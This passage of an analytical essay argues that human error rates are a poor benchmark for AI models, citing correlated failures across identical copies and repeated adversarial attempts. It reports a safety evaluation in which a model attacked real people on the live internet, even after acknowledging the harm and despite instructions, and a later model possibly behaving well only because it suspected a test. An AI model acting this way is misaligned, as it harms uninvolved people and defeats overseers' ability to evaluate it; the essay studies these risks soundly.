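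This comparison isn't quite fair. If people had answered those billion questions, each as carefully as the adviser, they would also have failed about 1,000 times, and we would have called nearly all of them competent and well-meaning. More uses mean more expected harm, but heavier use doesn't by itself make the model less aligned than the people it replaces. The failure rate we accept from people could be acceptable for the model too if its failures were as scattered as those of many separate people and as hard to provoke, but neither condition is likely to hold.

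If 10,000 pharmacists each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous error on any day, there will be one error a day on average, and more than five on only about one day in 1,700. If 10,000 copies of one program replace them, and a shared weakness creates a one in 10,000 chance each day that all the copies fail together, the average is still one error a day. Most years will pass without any errors, but over ten years there is a 31% chance of a day with 10,000 errors, which would overwhelm the hospitals. The formula for the chance of at least one failure makes the program look safer than the pharmacists, because it treats a day with 10,000 errors as a single event.

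Real copies fall somewhere in between, since random sampling makes them differ, but some situations affect them all. In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that models had attacked real people and organisations during one of its own cybersecurity tests. There was unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs across several models, and 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to replay the moment before Mythos 5's most serious attack. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 added, the model usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to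 attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Ten thousand copies of Mythos 5 in that situation would not have behaved like 10,000 people who each have an occasional lapse. But identical copies can make failures easier to correct, because a developer who finds the weakness can fix it in every copy at once, whereas 10,000 pharmacists would each need retraining. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, but they think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. A developer could therefore believe a weakness had been fixed when the model was behaving well only because it recognised a possible test.

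The human failure rate is even harder to apply to programs when people deliberately look for failures. A bank clerk might have a one in 10,000 chance of giving in each time a stranger asks for someone else's account details. If she calls her manager after the third attempt, the stranger's chance of success is about 0.03%. A program that starts every conversation afresh won't remember him, so he can keep trying. If the program is as likely as the clerk to give in on each attempt, he has a 63% chance of succeeding within 10,000 attempts. To limit his chance over those attempts to 0.03%, the program would need a failure rate of about three in 100 million per attempt, more than 3,000 times lower than the clerk's.

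A user who wants to cause a rare bad behaviour can also look for prompts that make it more likely, rather than repeat the same one. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues implies, under its assumptions, that such prompts exist. Once someone has found one, he can share it, and the rate of the behaviour among ordinary users is then weak evidence of the rate among people who have seen the prompt.

The bank could limit each customer to three attempts, watch for unusual requests, or require a member of staff to approve the release of account details. Any of these would reduce the number of failures without changing the model's tendencies, as the camera over the till does for the shop assistant. If the bank is judging the whole arrangement, it may be able to accept a failure rate per attempt as high as the clerk's. But it can't treat these safeguards as evidence that the model itself is aligned, although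 we seldom discount the manager's supervision when we call the clerk honest.
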